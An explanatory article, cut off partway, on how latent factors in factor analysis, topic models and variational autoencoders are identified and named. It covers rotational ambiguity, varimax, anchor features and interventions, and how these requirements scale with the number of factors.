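# Interpretability of generative latent-factor models: how factors are found and named, and what happens as their number grows

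## What is a generative latent-factor model, and what does it mean to read one?

A generative latent-factor model is a statistical model that explains each observation as the result of a few unmeasured quantities, called latent factors, plus random noise. An observation might be a student's exam marks, a newspaper article, the activity of the genes in one cell, or a photograph. The model infers the factors from regularities in the data, and anyone who wants to know what they represent has to work that out afterwards. The model is called "generative" because it can produce new observations of the same kind as the data by choosing values for the factors, passing them through a rule, and adding noise. Factor analysis, the oldest such model, comes from the study of mental tests. Topic models do something similar for text, and variational autoencoders (VAEs), which date from 2014, use neural networks.

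People fit these models for two reasons, which Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, call generation and understanding. For generation, the model's output only has to resemble the data closely, whatever the factors are. For understanding, the factors themselves matter. A biologist who fits a model to gene activity, for example, hopes that a factor will turn out to be a biological process. Generation has advanced a lot without much understanding, which suggests that it is easier.

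### The linear model, with six school subjects

Suppose each observation consists of D measured numbers, collected in a vector x, and the model has K factors, collected in a vector z, with K smaller than D (usually much smaller). The linear factor model is

$$x = Bz + \varepsilon.$$

B is a table with D rows and K columns. Its entries are the loadings: $b_{jk}$ is the weight with which factor k affects variable j. The last term, ε, is noise, independent from one variable to the next. In the standard version each factor follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the factors are independent of each other. Because the noise in one variable has nothing to do with the noise in another, the factors have to carry all the correlation between variables. If every variable has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the correlation that the model implies between variables i and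 j is just

$$b_{i1}b_{j1} + b_{i2}b_{j2} + \dots + b_{iK}b_{jK}.$$

For example, SimFIT's *factor analysis*, a tutorial for a statistics program, reproduces the correlations between the marks of 220 students in six subjects, which Lawley and Maxwell discussed in their 1971 textbook on the method. Students who do well in one subject tend to do well in the others, since all the correlations are positive, but the correlations vary widely. Arithmetic and algebra correlate at 0.595, and arithmetic and history at only 0.164. *Factor Analysis*, a worked example from Florida State University, gives the following loadings for two factors, after a rotation of the axes that leaves the fit unchanged.

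| Subject | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaelic | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| English | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| History | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Algebra | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Geometry | 0.75 | 0.15 |

Without the subject names in the left-hand column, the numbers here have no meaning. With them, most people would call factor 1 "mathematics" within a few seconds. Factor 2 is harder to name. "Language" suits Gaelic and English, but history has the largest loading. "Verbal ability", "humanities" and "essay writing" would all fit, and the loadings are not enough to decide between them.

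Once the factors have names, the table can be read as a set of predictions. For a student one standard deviation above average on factor 1 and one below on factor 2, the model predicts an arithmetic mark about 0.7 standard deviations above average, a history mark 0.82 below, and an English mark 0.31 below (0.35 minus 0.66). A squared loading is the share of a subject's variance that the factor accounts for, so factor 1 accounts for about 69% of the variance in arithmetic and 12% in English.

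The loadings in this table come from principal components, a shortcut that does not separate what the subjects share from the noise peculiar to each. They imply a correlation of 0.70 between arithmetic and algebra, which is too high. SimFIT fitted the full model by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the loadings and noise variances that make the data most probable. Those loadings imply correlations of 0.594 for arithmetic and algebra and 0.168 for arithmetic and history, both almost exactly right. The same two clusters of subjects appear with either method.

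Naming a factor adds a hypothesis to the arithmetic of fitting the model. *Factor Analysis*, an Oxford lecture by Lauritzen (2005), uses another set of six scores, this time from intelligence tests. Picture completion, block design and mazes form one group, reading comprehension and vocabulary form another, and a general score mixes the two. Lauritzen remarks that it is tempting to conclude that each group measures one thing, draws the axes that would represent the "dimensions of intelligence", and ends the lecture by asking, "Or is it all imagination?"

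### The same scheme for text and for neural networks

The linear model has three parts that recur throughout the family. The prior, p(z), is the distribution of the factors before any data are observed. The decoder is the rule that turns factor values into a predicted observation, which in the linear model is multiplication by B. The third part is noise, which together with the decoder gives p(x|z), the probability of an observation given the factors. Running the model forwards produces data, and running it backwards, from an observation to the factor values that probably produced it, gives the posterior, p(z|x). *From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI* (Chen, 2025) traces this scheme from probabilistic principal component analysis, a linear factor model in which every variable has the same noise variance, through topic models to VAEs.

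*Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) introduced the standard topic model, known as LDA. Each of its K topics is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. To generate a document, LDA first draws a set of topic proportions, such as 60% of one topic, 30% of another and a little of several more. The prior on these proportions is a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. For each word position, LDA then picks a topic at random according to the proportions and draws a word from that topic's distribution. The noise is the randomness in these picks.

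The topic model closely resembles factor analysis. If $\theta_k$ is the document's share of topic k and $\beta_{kw}$ is the probability of word w under that topic, then the probability that any given position holds the word w is $\theta_1\beta_{1w} + \dots + \theta_K\beta_{Kw}$. This is a weighted sum over factors, like one row of Bz. The topics correspond to the loadings, and the vocabulary size corresponds to D.

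A VAE keeps the normal prior of factor analysis and replaces the table B with a neural network f:

$$x = f(z) + \varepsilon.$$

A neural network lets factors act in ways that no weighted sum can express. Treppner, Binder and Hess (2022), in *Interpretable generative deep learning*, give an example from genetics in which two genes function only when the cell also expresses a third. A single linear factor is a weighted sum of the three activity levels, so its value can be about the same whether or not the first two genes are functioning. A neural network can learn one latent dimension that captures whether the third gene is on. However, we can no longer look up the relation between a latent dimension and a gene in a table, because it runs through layers of network weights, none of which means much by itself.

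| Model | Prior over factors | Decoder | Noise | What a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis | Normal | Table of loadings | Normal, its own variance for each variable | Loadings |
| LDA | Dirichlet | Mixture of K word distributions | Random draw of each word | Most probable words of each topic |
| VAE | Normal | Neural network | Normal, or a weighted coin for each black-or-white pixel | Latent traversals and extreme examples |

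### How a VAE learns its factors

Fitting any of these models by maximum likelihood means making the data as probable as possible, and the probability of one observation is an average over everything the factors could have been:

$$p(x) = \int p(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz.$$

The integral for p(x) can be computed exactly when the decoder is linear and the noise is normal, but not when the decoder is a neural network. The posterior then can't be computed exactly either, because p(z|x) = p(x|z)p(z)/p(x). So even with a perfectly good decoder, we would be unable to say which factor values belong to a given picture.

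The VAE gets around this with a second network, the encoder. It takes an observation x and outputs two numbers for each latent dimension, a mean $\mu_k(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_k(x)$. Together these define a normal distribution, q(z|x), that approximates the true posterior. The means estimate the factors, and the standard deviations give the uncertainty of those estimates. The same encoder is used for the whole data set, so the VAE doesn't need a new search for each observation.

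To train the two networks together, one needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p is the average, over draws from q, of the logarithm of q divided by p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, use it to split the log-probability of an observation into two pieces:

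$$\log p(x) = \mathcal{L}(x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big).$$

The second piece is the encoder's error, and nobody can compute it. But it cannot be negative, so the first piece, $\mathcal{L}$, can never exceed log p(x). Hence its name, the evidence lower bound or ELBO. Pushing the ELBO up does two useful things at once: it makes the data more probable under the decoder, at least approximately, and it brings the encoder closer to the true posterior. A little algebra puts it in a form that a computer can work with:

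$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term measures reconstruction. We encode x, draw factor values from the encoder's guess, decode them, and compute how probable the original x is given the result. With normal noise of fixed variance, this amounts to penalising the squared distance between x and its reconstruction. The second term is a different KL divergence from the earlier one, and compares the encoder's guess with the prior, the distribution the factors would have if the encoder had learned nothing from x.

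For a VAE with the usual normal distributions, the second term is a sum of penalties on the information each latent dimension carries about an observation. The penalty for dimension $k$ is $\tfrac12(\mu_k^2 + \sigma_k^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_k^2)$. If the encoder outputs a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the penalty is zero and the dimension carries no information about that observation. If it outputs a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, an unusual value with little uncertainty, the penalty is about 3.8. Using the dimension then improves the objective only if it raises the reconstruction term by more than 3.8.

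In each training step, the encoder turns a batch of observations into means and standard deviations. For each dimension, the program draws a random number e from a standard normal distribution and sets $z_k = \mu_k + \sigma_k e$. The decoder turns z into a reconstruction, and the program computes the two terms of the objective and adjusts both networks' weights slightly in the direction that raises the total. Writing the random draw this way, which Kingma and Welling call the reparameterization trick, lets the program calculate how a small change in μ or σ would alter the result. Neither term depends on whether a person could name the resulting dimensions.

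### What there is to read

In the linear model, a factor's loadings describe its effect completely, because raising factor k by one unit changes x by the k-th column of B, whatever the values of the other factors. A single table was therefore enough for the six subjects.

People usually read a topic by sorting the vocabulary by its probability in that topic and looking at the top words. Blei, Ng and Jordan fitted 100 topics to 16,000 Associated Press articles and printed the 15 leading words of four of them, under names they chose themselves. The name "Arts" is convincing for a topic whose leading words include film, music, movie, musical, actor, opera and theater. The "Education" list also starts with words that fit, such as school, students, schools, education and teachers, but further down it includes Manigat, Namphy and Haiti. Manigat and Namphy are the surnames of Haitian leaders of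 the 1980s. The name "Education" fits most of the list, but a reader who saw only the name would not expect the words about Haiti.

We can also read a model's topics by looking at a single document. For an article about a Hearst Foundation gift to Lincoln Center and other New York arts institutions, the model used mainly four topics. Blei and colleagues point out that LDA ignores word order, so it can assign the words of a single name, "William Randolph Hearst Foundation", to several topics.

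A VAE has no loading table or word list, so people look at examples. In a latent traversal, someone fixes all the latent dimensions but one, moves that one through a range of values, and lines up the decoder's outputs in a row. If the faces in the row turn gradually from left to right and nothing else about them changes, the dimension looks like "head angle". Moran and Aragam describe the ideal case, in which changing the dimension for style produces images in different styles without changing their content. Because the decoder f is nonlinear, the effect of moving one dimension can depend on the values of the others, so a row only shows what the dimension does at the values where the others were fixed.

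The alternative is to run the encoder over the data set, sort the observations by their value on one dimension, and compare those at the top with those at the bottom. Because these are real observations, they contain no artefacts of the decoder. But real observations differ in many ways at once. If the top twenty photographs all show smiling people outdoors, you can't tell from sorting alone whether the dimension tracks the smile or the daylight.

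### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Writers on these models use "interpretable" for at least four different properties, and a model can have some of them without the others.

In the least demanding sense, reading a generative latent-factor model means being able to name one of its factors. Even this is not guaranteed. Moran and Aragam note that the factors from principal component analysis are mathematically well defined but often lack a clear interpretation.

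Moran and Aragam ask for a stronger property, which is that each dimension has the same interpretation for every observation. If a dimension stands for the rotation of an object, it should do so in every image. A dimension that rotates chairs but lengthens the legs of tables lacks this property, though someone who checked only chairs would not notice.

Reading a factor also depends on whether people agree about what it means. Moran and Aragam argue that "meaningful" has no formal definition and depends on context; even "size" may refer to physical size, file size or population size. If one analyst calls factor 2 in the school data "verbal ability" and another calls it "humanities", both have succeeded in naming it, but they would make different predictions about a seventh subject, such as music history taught mostly by listening.

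The last property belongs to the whole set of factors. A set has it if a person can hold all the factors in mind and see how they combine to produce an observation. A person can easily do this with two factors of school performance, but not with a hundred topics, even if each topic has a perfect name. Of the four properties, only this one must get harder to satisfy as K rises, because there are more factors to hold in mind. Whether the other three also get harder to satisfy is an empirical question.

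### The supposed price of more factors

A common view is that increasing the number of factors, K, gives a model more capacity but makes it harder to read. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* reports a related division in the field between classic single-layer models, which are considered interpretable but limited in capacity, and deep models, which are considered higher in capacity but less interpretable.

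The half about capacity is close to a theorem. A linear model with K factors is a special case of one with K + 1, with the extra factor's loadings all set to zero, so adding a factor cannot worsen the best achievable fit to the same data. In Lauritzen's intelligence-test example, the deviance, a measure of misfit, drops from 75.56 with one factor to 6.07 with two. The degrees of freedom left to test the model, $\tfrac12[(D-K)^2 - (D+K)]$, fall from 9 with one factor to 4 with two and 0 with three, so the fit of a three-factor model could not be tested. The argument for a VAE is much the same, since the decoder can ignore an extra dimension and the encoder can leave it at its prior without increasing the loss, although training may not find the best solution.

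There is less evidence for the half about readability. *A Controllable Appearance Representation for Flexible Transfer and Editing* (2025) compares models of visual appearance with three to ten latent dimensions and settles on six. It reports that larger spaces "dilute information in more dimensions", which makes them less interpretable, while smaller ones pack the same information into fewer dimensions and often disentangle it worse, meaning that a single dimension mixes several sources of variation. The comparison relies on one numerical score for interpretability and another for disentanglement, over a narrow range of K. *Quasi Monte Carlo methods enable extremely low-dimensional deep generative models* (2026) recommends its very small models where interpretability comes first, and concedes that they have little to offer people who would give that up for the best sample quality. These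 models also stay small because their training method needs a number of sample points that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

*Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (2020) reports a contrary result for generative adversarial networks, image generators trained to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. It searches their latent space for K directions that a person can interpret. In BigGAN, a large generator of photographs, human raters found 30% of directions interpretable when K was 15, 75% when it was 90, and 69% when it was 120, so the number of interpretable directions rose from 5 to 83. In a small generator of handwritten digits, the share fell slightly, from 50% to 46%, as K rose from 16 to 128. K is the number of directions sought in an already trained generator, so raising it adds no capacity, and the result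 concerns only readability. The larger sets also often contained duplicates. A larger set gives more choice to someone looking for a single direction to name, but someone who wants to know everything the generator can vary has a longer list to read, with repeats in it.

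## Why does a good fit not settle which factors are found?

The loading table for the six school subjects is one of infinitely many that fit the marks equally well. We can make another by replacing its two factors with factor A, which is (factor 1 + factor 2)/√2, and factor B, which is (factor 2 − factor 1)/√2. The same formulas turn each subject's old loadings into its new ones.

| Subject | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor A | Factor B |
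|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaelic | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| English | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| History | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.69 | −0.48 |
| Algebra | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.70 | −0.45 |
| Geometry | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.64 | −0.42 |

Every subject has a loading between 0.58 and 0.71 on factor A, so most people would call it "general ability". Factor B has positive loadings for Gaelic, English and history and negative ones for the three branches of mathematics, which suggests a name like "leaning towards words over numbers". Factors 1 and 2, by contrast, look like two separate abilities. Early psychologists faced much the same choice. Charles Spearman, who founded factor analysis in 1904, explained test scores by one general factor. Louis Thurstone, who extended the method to several factors in the 1930s, looked for separate primary abilities.

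Both tables imply the same correlations. For arithmetic and algebra, factors A and B give 0.69 × 0.70 + 0.48 × 0.45 = 0.70, the same as factors 1 and 2, and for arithmetic and history both pairs give 0.12. The predicted marks for each student are also the same, but the description of the student changes. The student from the earlier example, one standard deviation above average on factor 1 and one below on factor 2, is exactly average on factor A and 1.41 standard deviations below average on factor B. A teacher using the first table would describe this student as good at mathematics and weak in languages, while a teacher using the second would report average ability and a strong leaning towards numbers.

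### The rotation argument

Factors A and B are the old axes turned by 45 degrees, and any other angle would have worked. In general, let P be a rotation matrix with K rows and K columns, which means that $PP^\top$ is the identity. Inserting $PP^\top$ between the loadings and the factors changes nothing:

$$x = Bz + \varepsilon = (BP)(P^\top z) + \varepsilon.$$

The new loadings are BP and the new factors are $P^\top z$. The new factors also follow the standard normal prior, so this is a factor model of the same kind. The prior is unchanged because the density of z is proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac12(z_1^2 + \dots + z_K^2))$, which depends only on the distance from the origin, and a rotation doesn't change distances. The two models therefore give every data set the same probability, and more data can't help us choose between them. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*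 (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) traces the formal result to Anderson and Rubin in 1956 and quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi's reaction to factors that anyone can rotate without consequences: "how on Earth can we interpret them?"

The same argument applies to any decoder f. Let g be a decoder that applies P and then f. It gives the same output from the rotated factors as f gives from the original ones. If the first layer of f multiplies z by a table of weights W, then g is the same network with WP in place of W, so it is no larger or more complicated. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) point out in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* that this swap leaves p(x) unchanged but alters p(z|x), so each photograph gets different factor values.

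A nonlinear decoder can absorb much more than rotations. With two factors, for example, we could turn each point around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. The cloud of points stays normal, and a flexible decoder can undo the swirl. A straight line along one of the new axes corresponds to a spiral in the old ones, so a latent traversal in the new model would change both old factors at once. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the problem arises with any fixed prior, normal or not, and Locatello and colleagues proved a related impossibility theorem about disentanglement without labels. (The objective used to train a VAE is not completely indifferent to the axes, because the encoder treats each dimension separately. The likelihood that it approximates is indifferent.)

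Models without a decoder have the same difficulty. *DSReg* (2026) describes it for LeJEPA, a method that trains an encoder without reconstructing the data, and for any objective that depends only on the distribution of the learned factors. If the factors are normal, a rotation can mix all of them without changing the objective's value, so the information that fixes the axes has to come from something other than the factors' distribution.

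### Counting the angles

A rotation of two factors is described by one angle, and a rotation of K factors by K(K−1)/2 angles, one for each pair of axes. P has K² entries, but each of its K columns must have length one and each pair of columns must be at right angles. These K(K+1)/2 conditions leave K(K−1)/2 entries free, which is 10 for K = 5 and 1,225 for K = 50. The degrees-of-freedom formula in Lauritzen's intelligence-test example counts DK loadings and D noise variances as parameters, then subtracts K(K−1)/2 because that many have no effect on the fit.

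Thurstone encountered the same number in practice. He rotated axes by hand and checked the result on scatter plots, one for each pair of factors. He trusted a solution only when all K(K−1)/2 plots looked right. With 50 factors, he would have had 1,225 plots to inspect.

A single assumption can nevertheless remove all the angles, whatever K is, if no rotation preserves it except those that reorder the factors or flip their signs. The oldest example is triangular loadings, where the first variable depends only on factor 1, the second only on factors 1 and 2, and so on up to the K-th, with positive numbers on the diagonal. Let L be the first K rows of such a table. If a rotation P produces another table of the same form, with first K rows L′ = LP, then $P = L^{-1}L'$ must be triangular too. Because P is a rotation, its columns have length one and are at right angles, so it can only have 1 or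 −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The positive diagonals of L and L′ rule out −1, so P is the identity.

The assumption does require more zeros as the number of factors K grows, though. Triangular loadings contain K(K−1)/2 zeros, one for each angle of rotation. *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) treats this as the minimal number of zeros needed to fix the rotation of uncorrelated factors, and determines which arrangements of that many zeros fix it.

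### Restricting the loadings

*When it counts* (2023) calls triangular loadings the most popular solution in econometrics, statistics and machine learning. But they make the meaning of the factors depend on the order of the variables. If Gaelic comes first in the school data, factor 1 has to point in Gaelic's direction, and history loads 0.78 on it and arithmetic 0.38. If arithmetic comes first, history loads 0.15 and arithmetic 0.84. Reordering the variables changes factor 1 from mostly verbal to mostly mathematical, even though the fit is the same.

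*Inferring constructs of effective teaching from classroom observations* (2015) objects to the triangular restriction because nothing about teaching justified the pattern of zeros and because, with the usual Bayesian priors, even the estimated share of variance that the factors explain would have depended on the order of the measures. *Order-invariant prior specification in Bayesian factor analysis* (2014) changes the prior so that the order no longer affects the modelled correlations, but the individual factors are still tied to the first K variables. *When it counts* allows any K of the D variables to define the factors, and they don't have to be specified in advance.

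Anchor features, observed variables that each depend on only one factor, are a more natural choice when some measurements are very specific. Moran and Aragam describe a result by Bing and colleagues showing that the loadings can be identified if every factor has at least two anchors. The factors may be correlated within limits. Researchers don't need to know beforehand which variables are anchors, because two anchors of the same factor covary unusually strongly. In topic models, an anchor is a word that occurs in only one topic.

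This works only if the anchors exist. In the school data, history is nearly an anchor for factor 2, but factor 1 has none, because arithmetic, algebra and geometry all have small loadings on factor 2 as well. The assumption is hard to believe for photographs if the variables are pixels, since lighting, position and colour can all affect the same pixel. In *Identifiable and interpretable nonparametric factor analysis*, Xu, Winter and colleagues (2025) make artificial anchors instead. They run a separate dimension-reduction algorithm on the data, append its K outputs as extra variables, and tie each output to its own factor, but the factors then depend on what that algorithm found.

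Thurstone's solution was sparse loadings. He preferred the rotation with the fewest non-zero loadings in each row, and called this simple structure. Moran and Aragam describe a modern version, the subset condition, which requires that the set of variables affected by one factor never lies wholly inside the set affected by another. Anchor features are a special case. In a nonlinear decoder, the counterpart of the loadings is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each factor changes slightly. Rhodes and Lee found experimentally that penalising the size of the Jacobian's entries helped to break the rotational symmetry of VAEs, and *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) offers a theoretical justification for this finding.

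Assuming that loadings are sparse can lead to the wrong factors. Factors 1 and 2 have several loadings near zero and "general ability" has none, so a search for simple structure would choose factors 1 and 2 even if general ability were the true cause of the marks. Someone who assumes sparse loadings has therefore settled the disagreement between Spearman and Thurstone before looking at the data.

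### Restricting the distribution of the factors

All the ambiguity in the linear model comes from the normal prior, which looks the same after any rotation. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) makes the general point that the distribution of the factors alone determines which rotations remain possible. If the true factors aren't normal, fewer rotations may be possible.

A model that assumes normal factors can fit the data well even when the true factors are not normal. Xu and colleagues generated ten variables from two independent factors. One was U-shaped, with most values near its two extremes, and the other had a long tail on one side. The normal factor model reconstructed the sample well, but when they drew new factor values from the normal prior and generated new data, the data looked quite unlike the original sample.

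The shape that the normal model misses can show where the axes are. Suppose two factors are independent and each is usually close to zero but occasionally large. They are rarely large at the same time, so a scatter plot looks like a cross with its arms along the axes. Rotating the factors tilts the cross, and the rotated factors are no longer independent, since a point far out on an arm now has a large value on both. Maxwell's theorem (1860) states that the normal distribution is the only one for which independent variables stay independent under every rotation. Independent component analysis (ICA) builds on this. If x = Bz and the factors z are independent and non-normal, the data determine B up to the order and scale of its columns. This still holds if one factor is normal, but not if two are, because those two can be rotated without changing the distribution of the data.

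Varimax, which Henry Kaiser proposed in 1958, is a much older way of choosing a rotation, and for decades it had no such justification. It takes a table with n rows and K columns, which may hold loadings or factor values, and looks for the rotation that maximises

$$v = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_{ik}^4 - \left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_{ik}^2\right)^2\right],$$

where $u_{ik}$ is an entry of the rotated table. The bracket is the variance of the squared entries in column k, so it is large when a column has a few big entries and many small ones. For the school loadings, v is 0.163 for factors 1 and 2 and 0.011 for A and B. Users of varimax found that the rotated factors were easier to interpret, while their textbooks told them that every rotation fitted equally well.

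Rohe and Zeng showed that if the factors are independent and each has kurtosis above 3, then with unlimited data the varimax rotation recovers them up to order and sign, for any K. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a variable's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. It is 3 for a normal variable and usually higher for one with heavy tails. Rohe and Zeng also proved that any non-constant variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time has kurtosis above 3. For instance, a factor that is 0 in 90% of cases and otherwise 1 or −1 with equal probability has a kurtosis of 10. This explains why Thurstone's search for zeros often worked, and why he looked for "radial streaks" in his plots. They found such streaks when they plotted the leading principal components of a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles by 102,660 words. The streaks lay at odd angles,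 and varimax lined them up with the axes.

The theorem doesn't cover every use of varimax. A high v for the school loadings shows that the table is simple, but it doesn't show that mathematical and verbal ability are independent or heavy-tailed. The U-shaped factor in Xu and colleagues' example has a kurtosis of about 1.4, so the theorem gives no guarantee for varimax there, though ICA can handle it.

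Finding the right rotation also takes more data as the number of factors, K, grows. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, studied an idealised case with no noise, where only the rotation is unknown. They found that the number of observations has to grow roughly as K². If it grows more slowly, varimax almost certainly gets the rotation wrong once K is large. Going from 5 factors to 50 therefore takes about 100 times as much data, and more if the factors are close to normally distributed.

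Independence is a strong assumption for abilities, which tend to be correlated. Analysts who drop it can use an oblique rotation, which Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, define as any invertible transformation that keeps each factor's variance at one. That leaves K(K−1) free numbers, twice as many as before. Cui and Xu also show that yes-or-no data, such as answers to test questions, add another ambiguity when the distribution of the factors is completely unknown. For almost any set of loadings, one can change the loadings slightly and adjust the distribution of the factors so that the probabilities of all answers stay exactly the same. This ambiguity shrinks very fast as the number of questions grows. The ambiguity from rotation does not shrink, and Cui and Xu measure error in a way that ignores it.

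### Using extra data

Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that when the decoder is nonlinear, assuming the factors are independent and non-normal is not enough to identify them. Moran and Aragam review several restrictions that are enough, including nonlinear versions of anchor features and a prior made of distinct normal clusters. Many other identification results rely on extra data.

The identifiable VAE (iVAE) of Khemakhem and colleagues requires an auxiliary variable u for each observation, such as a class label or the period in which it was recorded. It replaces the fixed prior p(z) with p(z|u). The factors are independent within each value of u, but their means and variances can change with u, while the decoder stays the same. For example, factor 1 might vary a lot and factor 2 very little in one period, so the cloud of factor values is an ellipse stretched along the first axis. In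 another period, it might be stretched along the second. A rotated model would need tilted ellipses, in which the factors are correlated, and this would violate the independence assumption. If only the means change, the clouds stay round, and Khemakhem and colleagues prove that rotated models are then still possible.

The theorem requires at least mK + 1 different values of u, where m is the number of features of each factor's distribution that change (two for a mean and a variance). The changes must also vary enough that no factor's changes follow from those of the others. Khemakhem and colleagues tested iVAE on artificial data with 40 periods of 1,000 observations each. With five factors, the average correlation between the true factors and their best matches in the model was above 0.95. A standard VAE and two variants intended to disentangle factors did much worse, and the gap tended to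 widen as the number of factors rose from two to five. The artificial data satisfied the theorem's assumptions by design, so the test shows the method can work when they hold. A later correction withdrew the claim that the theorem also covers discrete observations.

Experiments are another source of extra data, especially in biology, where researchers can disable a gene and measure the cell again. Each experimental condition is an environment. If an intervention acts on one factor and doesn't change the decoder, comparing environments can reveal which factor it acted on. Methods that use these comparisons are also meant to identify which factors cause others, so they can't assume the factors are independent.

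Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, give an example of two models that one intervention can't separate. In the first, factor 2 influences factor 1:

$$z_1 = -z_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad x_1 = -2z_1 + 2z_2, \qquad x_2 = 2z_1 - z_2.$$

In the second model, the factors are independent, with $x_1 = -2z_1 + 4z_2$ and $x_2 = 2z_1 - 3z_2$. Substituting the first model's equation for $z_1$ into its formulas for $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives the second model's formulas, with the noise in place of $z_1$. The two models therefore imply the same covariances, even after an experiment that cuts the variance of factor 2 to a quarter. An experiment that stopped factor 2 from influencing factor 1 would distinguish them. Squires and colleagues prove that one such intervention on each factor, together with ordinary data, is enough to identify the factors in linear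 models, and in the worst case every factor needs one.

*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) reduces the number of environments needed to about the logarithm of K by letting each intervention affect several factors at once. Researchers don't need to know which factors an intervention affects, but for every pair of factors, some environment must affect the first but not the second, and another must affect the second but not the first. Eight environments are enough for 50 factors, because there are 70 ways to choose four environments out of eight, and each factor can be affected in a different set of four. The method requires a linear decoder without measurement noise, and data from two settings between which the random variation of each factor changes by a different ratio. With a general nonlinear decoder, the number of environments required in *Causal Representation Learning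 from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) grows with both the number of factors and the number of links between them.

The table compares how these requirements grow.

| Assumption | Requirement | K = 5 | K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular loadings | Zeros in the right places | 10 | 1,225 |
| Anchor features | Variables that depend on one factor | 10 | 100 |
| Varimax | Relative number of observations | 1 | about 100 |
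| Auxiliary variable that changes means and variances | Different values of u | 11 | 101 |
| Interventions on one factor each | Interventions | 5 | 50 |
| Interventions on several factors each | Interventions | 4 | 8 |

None of these methods has a maximum K in principle. In practice, a larger K requires more assumptions or more data, and an analyst who adds factors without either may get factors that the data don't determine.

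### Identifiable factors can still lack a meaning

*Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* stresses that some uncertainty remains about each individual's factor values even when the rotation is settled. And if the factors were fully identifiable, so that two analysts with enough data would find the same ones, the analysts might still be unable to say what the factors mean.

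Principal components are the standard example. The first component is the direction in which the data vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it. As long as the amounts of variation differ, this rule gives a unique answer up to sign. For the school subjects, the first component lies about 39 degrees from factor 1, close to the 45 degrees of factor A, so it looks like general ability, and the second component looks like the leaning towards words. Both happen to be easy to name, but the rule depends only on variance, so there is no reason to expect its directions to match concepts that people have words for. In the *New York Times* data, the components were as well defined before varimax as after it, but before it the streaks ran at an angle to them, so an article on a single streak had sizeable values on several components.

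Moran and Aragam distinguish the question of whether anyone can interpret a factor from the question of whether the interpretation is a meaningful concept. Identifiability helps answer part of the first question but not the second. To answer the second, researchers usually need information from outside the model, such as labels that people have given the data. Some methods require the factors to predict those labels.

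People can easily name factors that are not identifiable. "General ability" is as natural a name as "mathematics", and a model with either factor fits the exam marks equally well. A convincing name is therefore no evidence that a factor fits the data better than its rotations.

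## How does a variational autoencoder separate factors without labels?

A normal prior looks the same after any rotation, so the probability of the data does not depend on which set of latent axes a VAE uses. Yet a VAE trained on photographs of faces, without any labels, may end up with one dimension that turns the head and changes little else. One explanation is that the divergence term in the training objective favours independent factors. The other is that a shortcut in the encoder, adopted to save computation, happens to fix the axes.

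### A larger weight on the divergence term

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, put a weight β, usually larger than 1, on the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE objective. A larger β increases the penalty for encoding information in the latent dimensions. For a dimension with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty is about 3.8 in an ordinary VAE and about 15.2 with β = 4. Using the dimension improves the objective only if it raises the reconstruction term by more than the penalty. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) describes this as constricting the capacity of the latent dimensions, which encourages a more factorised code.

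When the decoder's noise is normal with variance σ², we can also interpret β as scaling that variance. The reconstruction term is then $-\|x - f(z)\|^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. Dividing the whole objective by β doesn't change which networks maximise it, but it replaces σ² with βσ². A β-VAE with β = 4 is therefore an ordinary VAE with four times the noise variance. Details smaller than the assumed noise are not worth encoding, which is why a high β gives blurry reconstructions.

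The data don't determine what β should be. Higgins and colleagues suggest choosing it with a few labels or by looking at the generated images, so choosing β requires human judgement even though training uses no labels.

### Where total correlation appears

Suppose we run the encoder over the whole data set and pool the factor values it produces. Their distribution, q(z), is the average of q(z|x) over all observations. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, use it to split the divergence term into three parts. They write the ratio inside the logarithm as a product,

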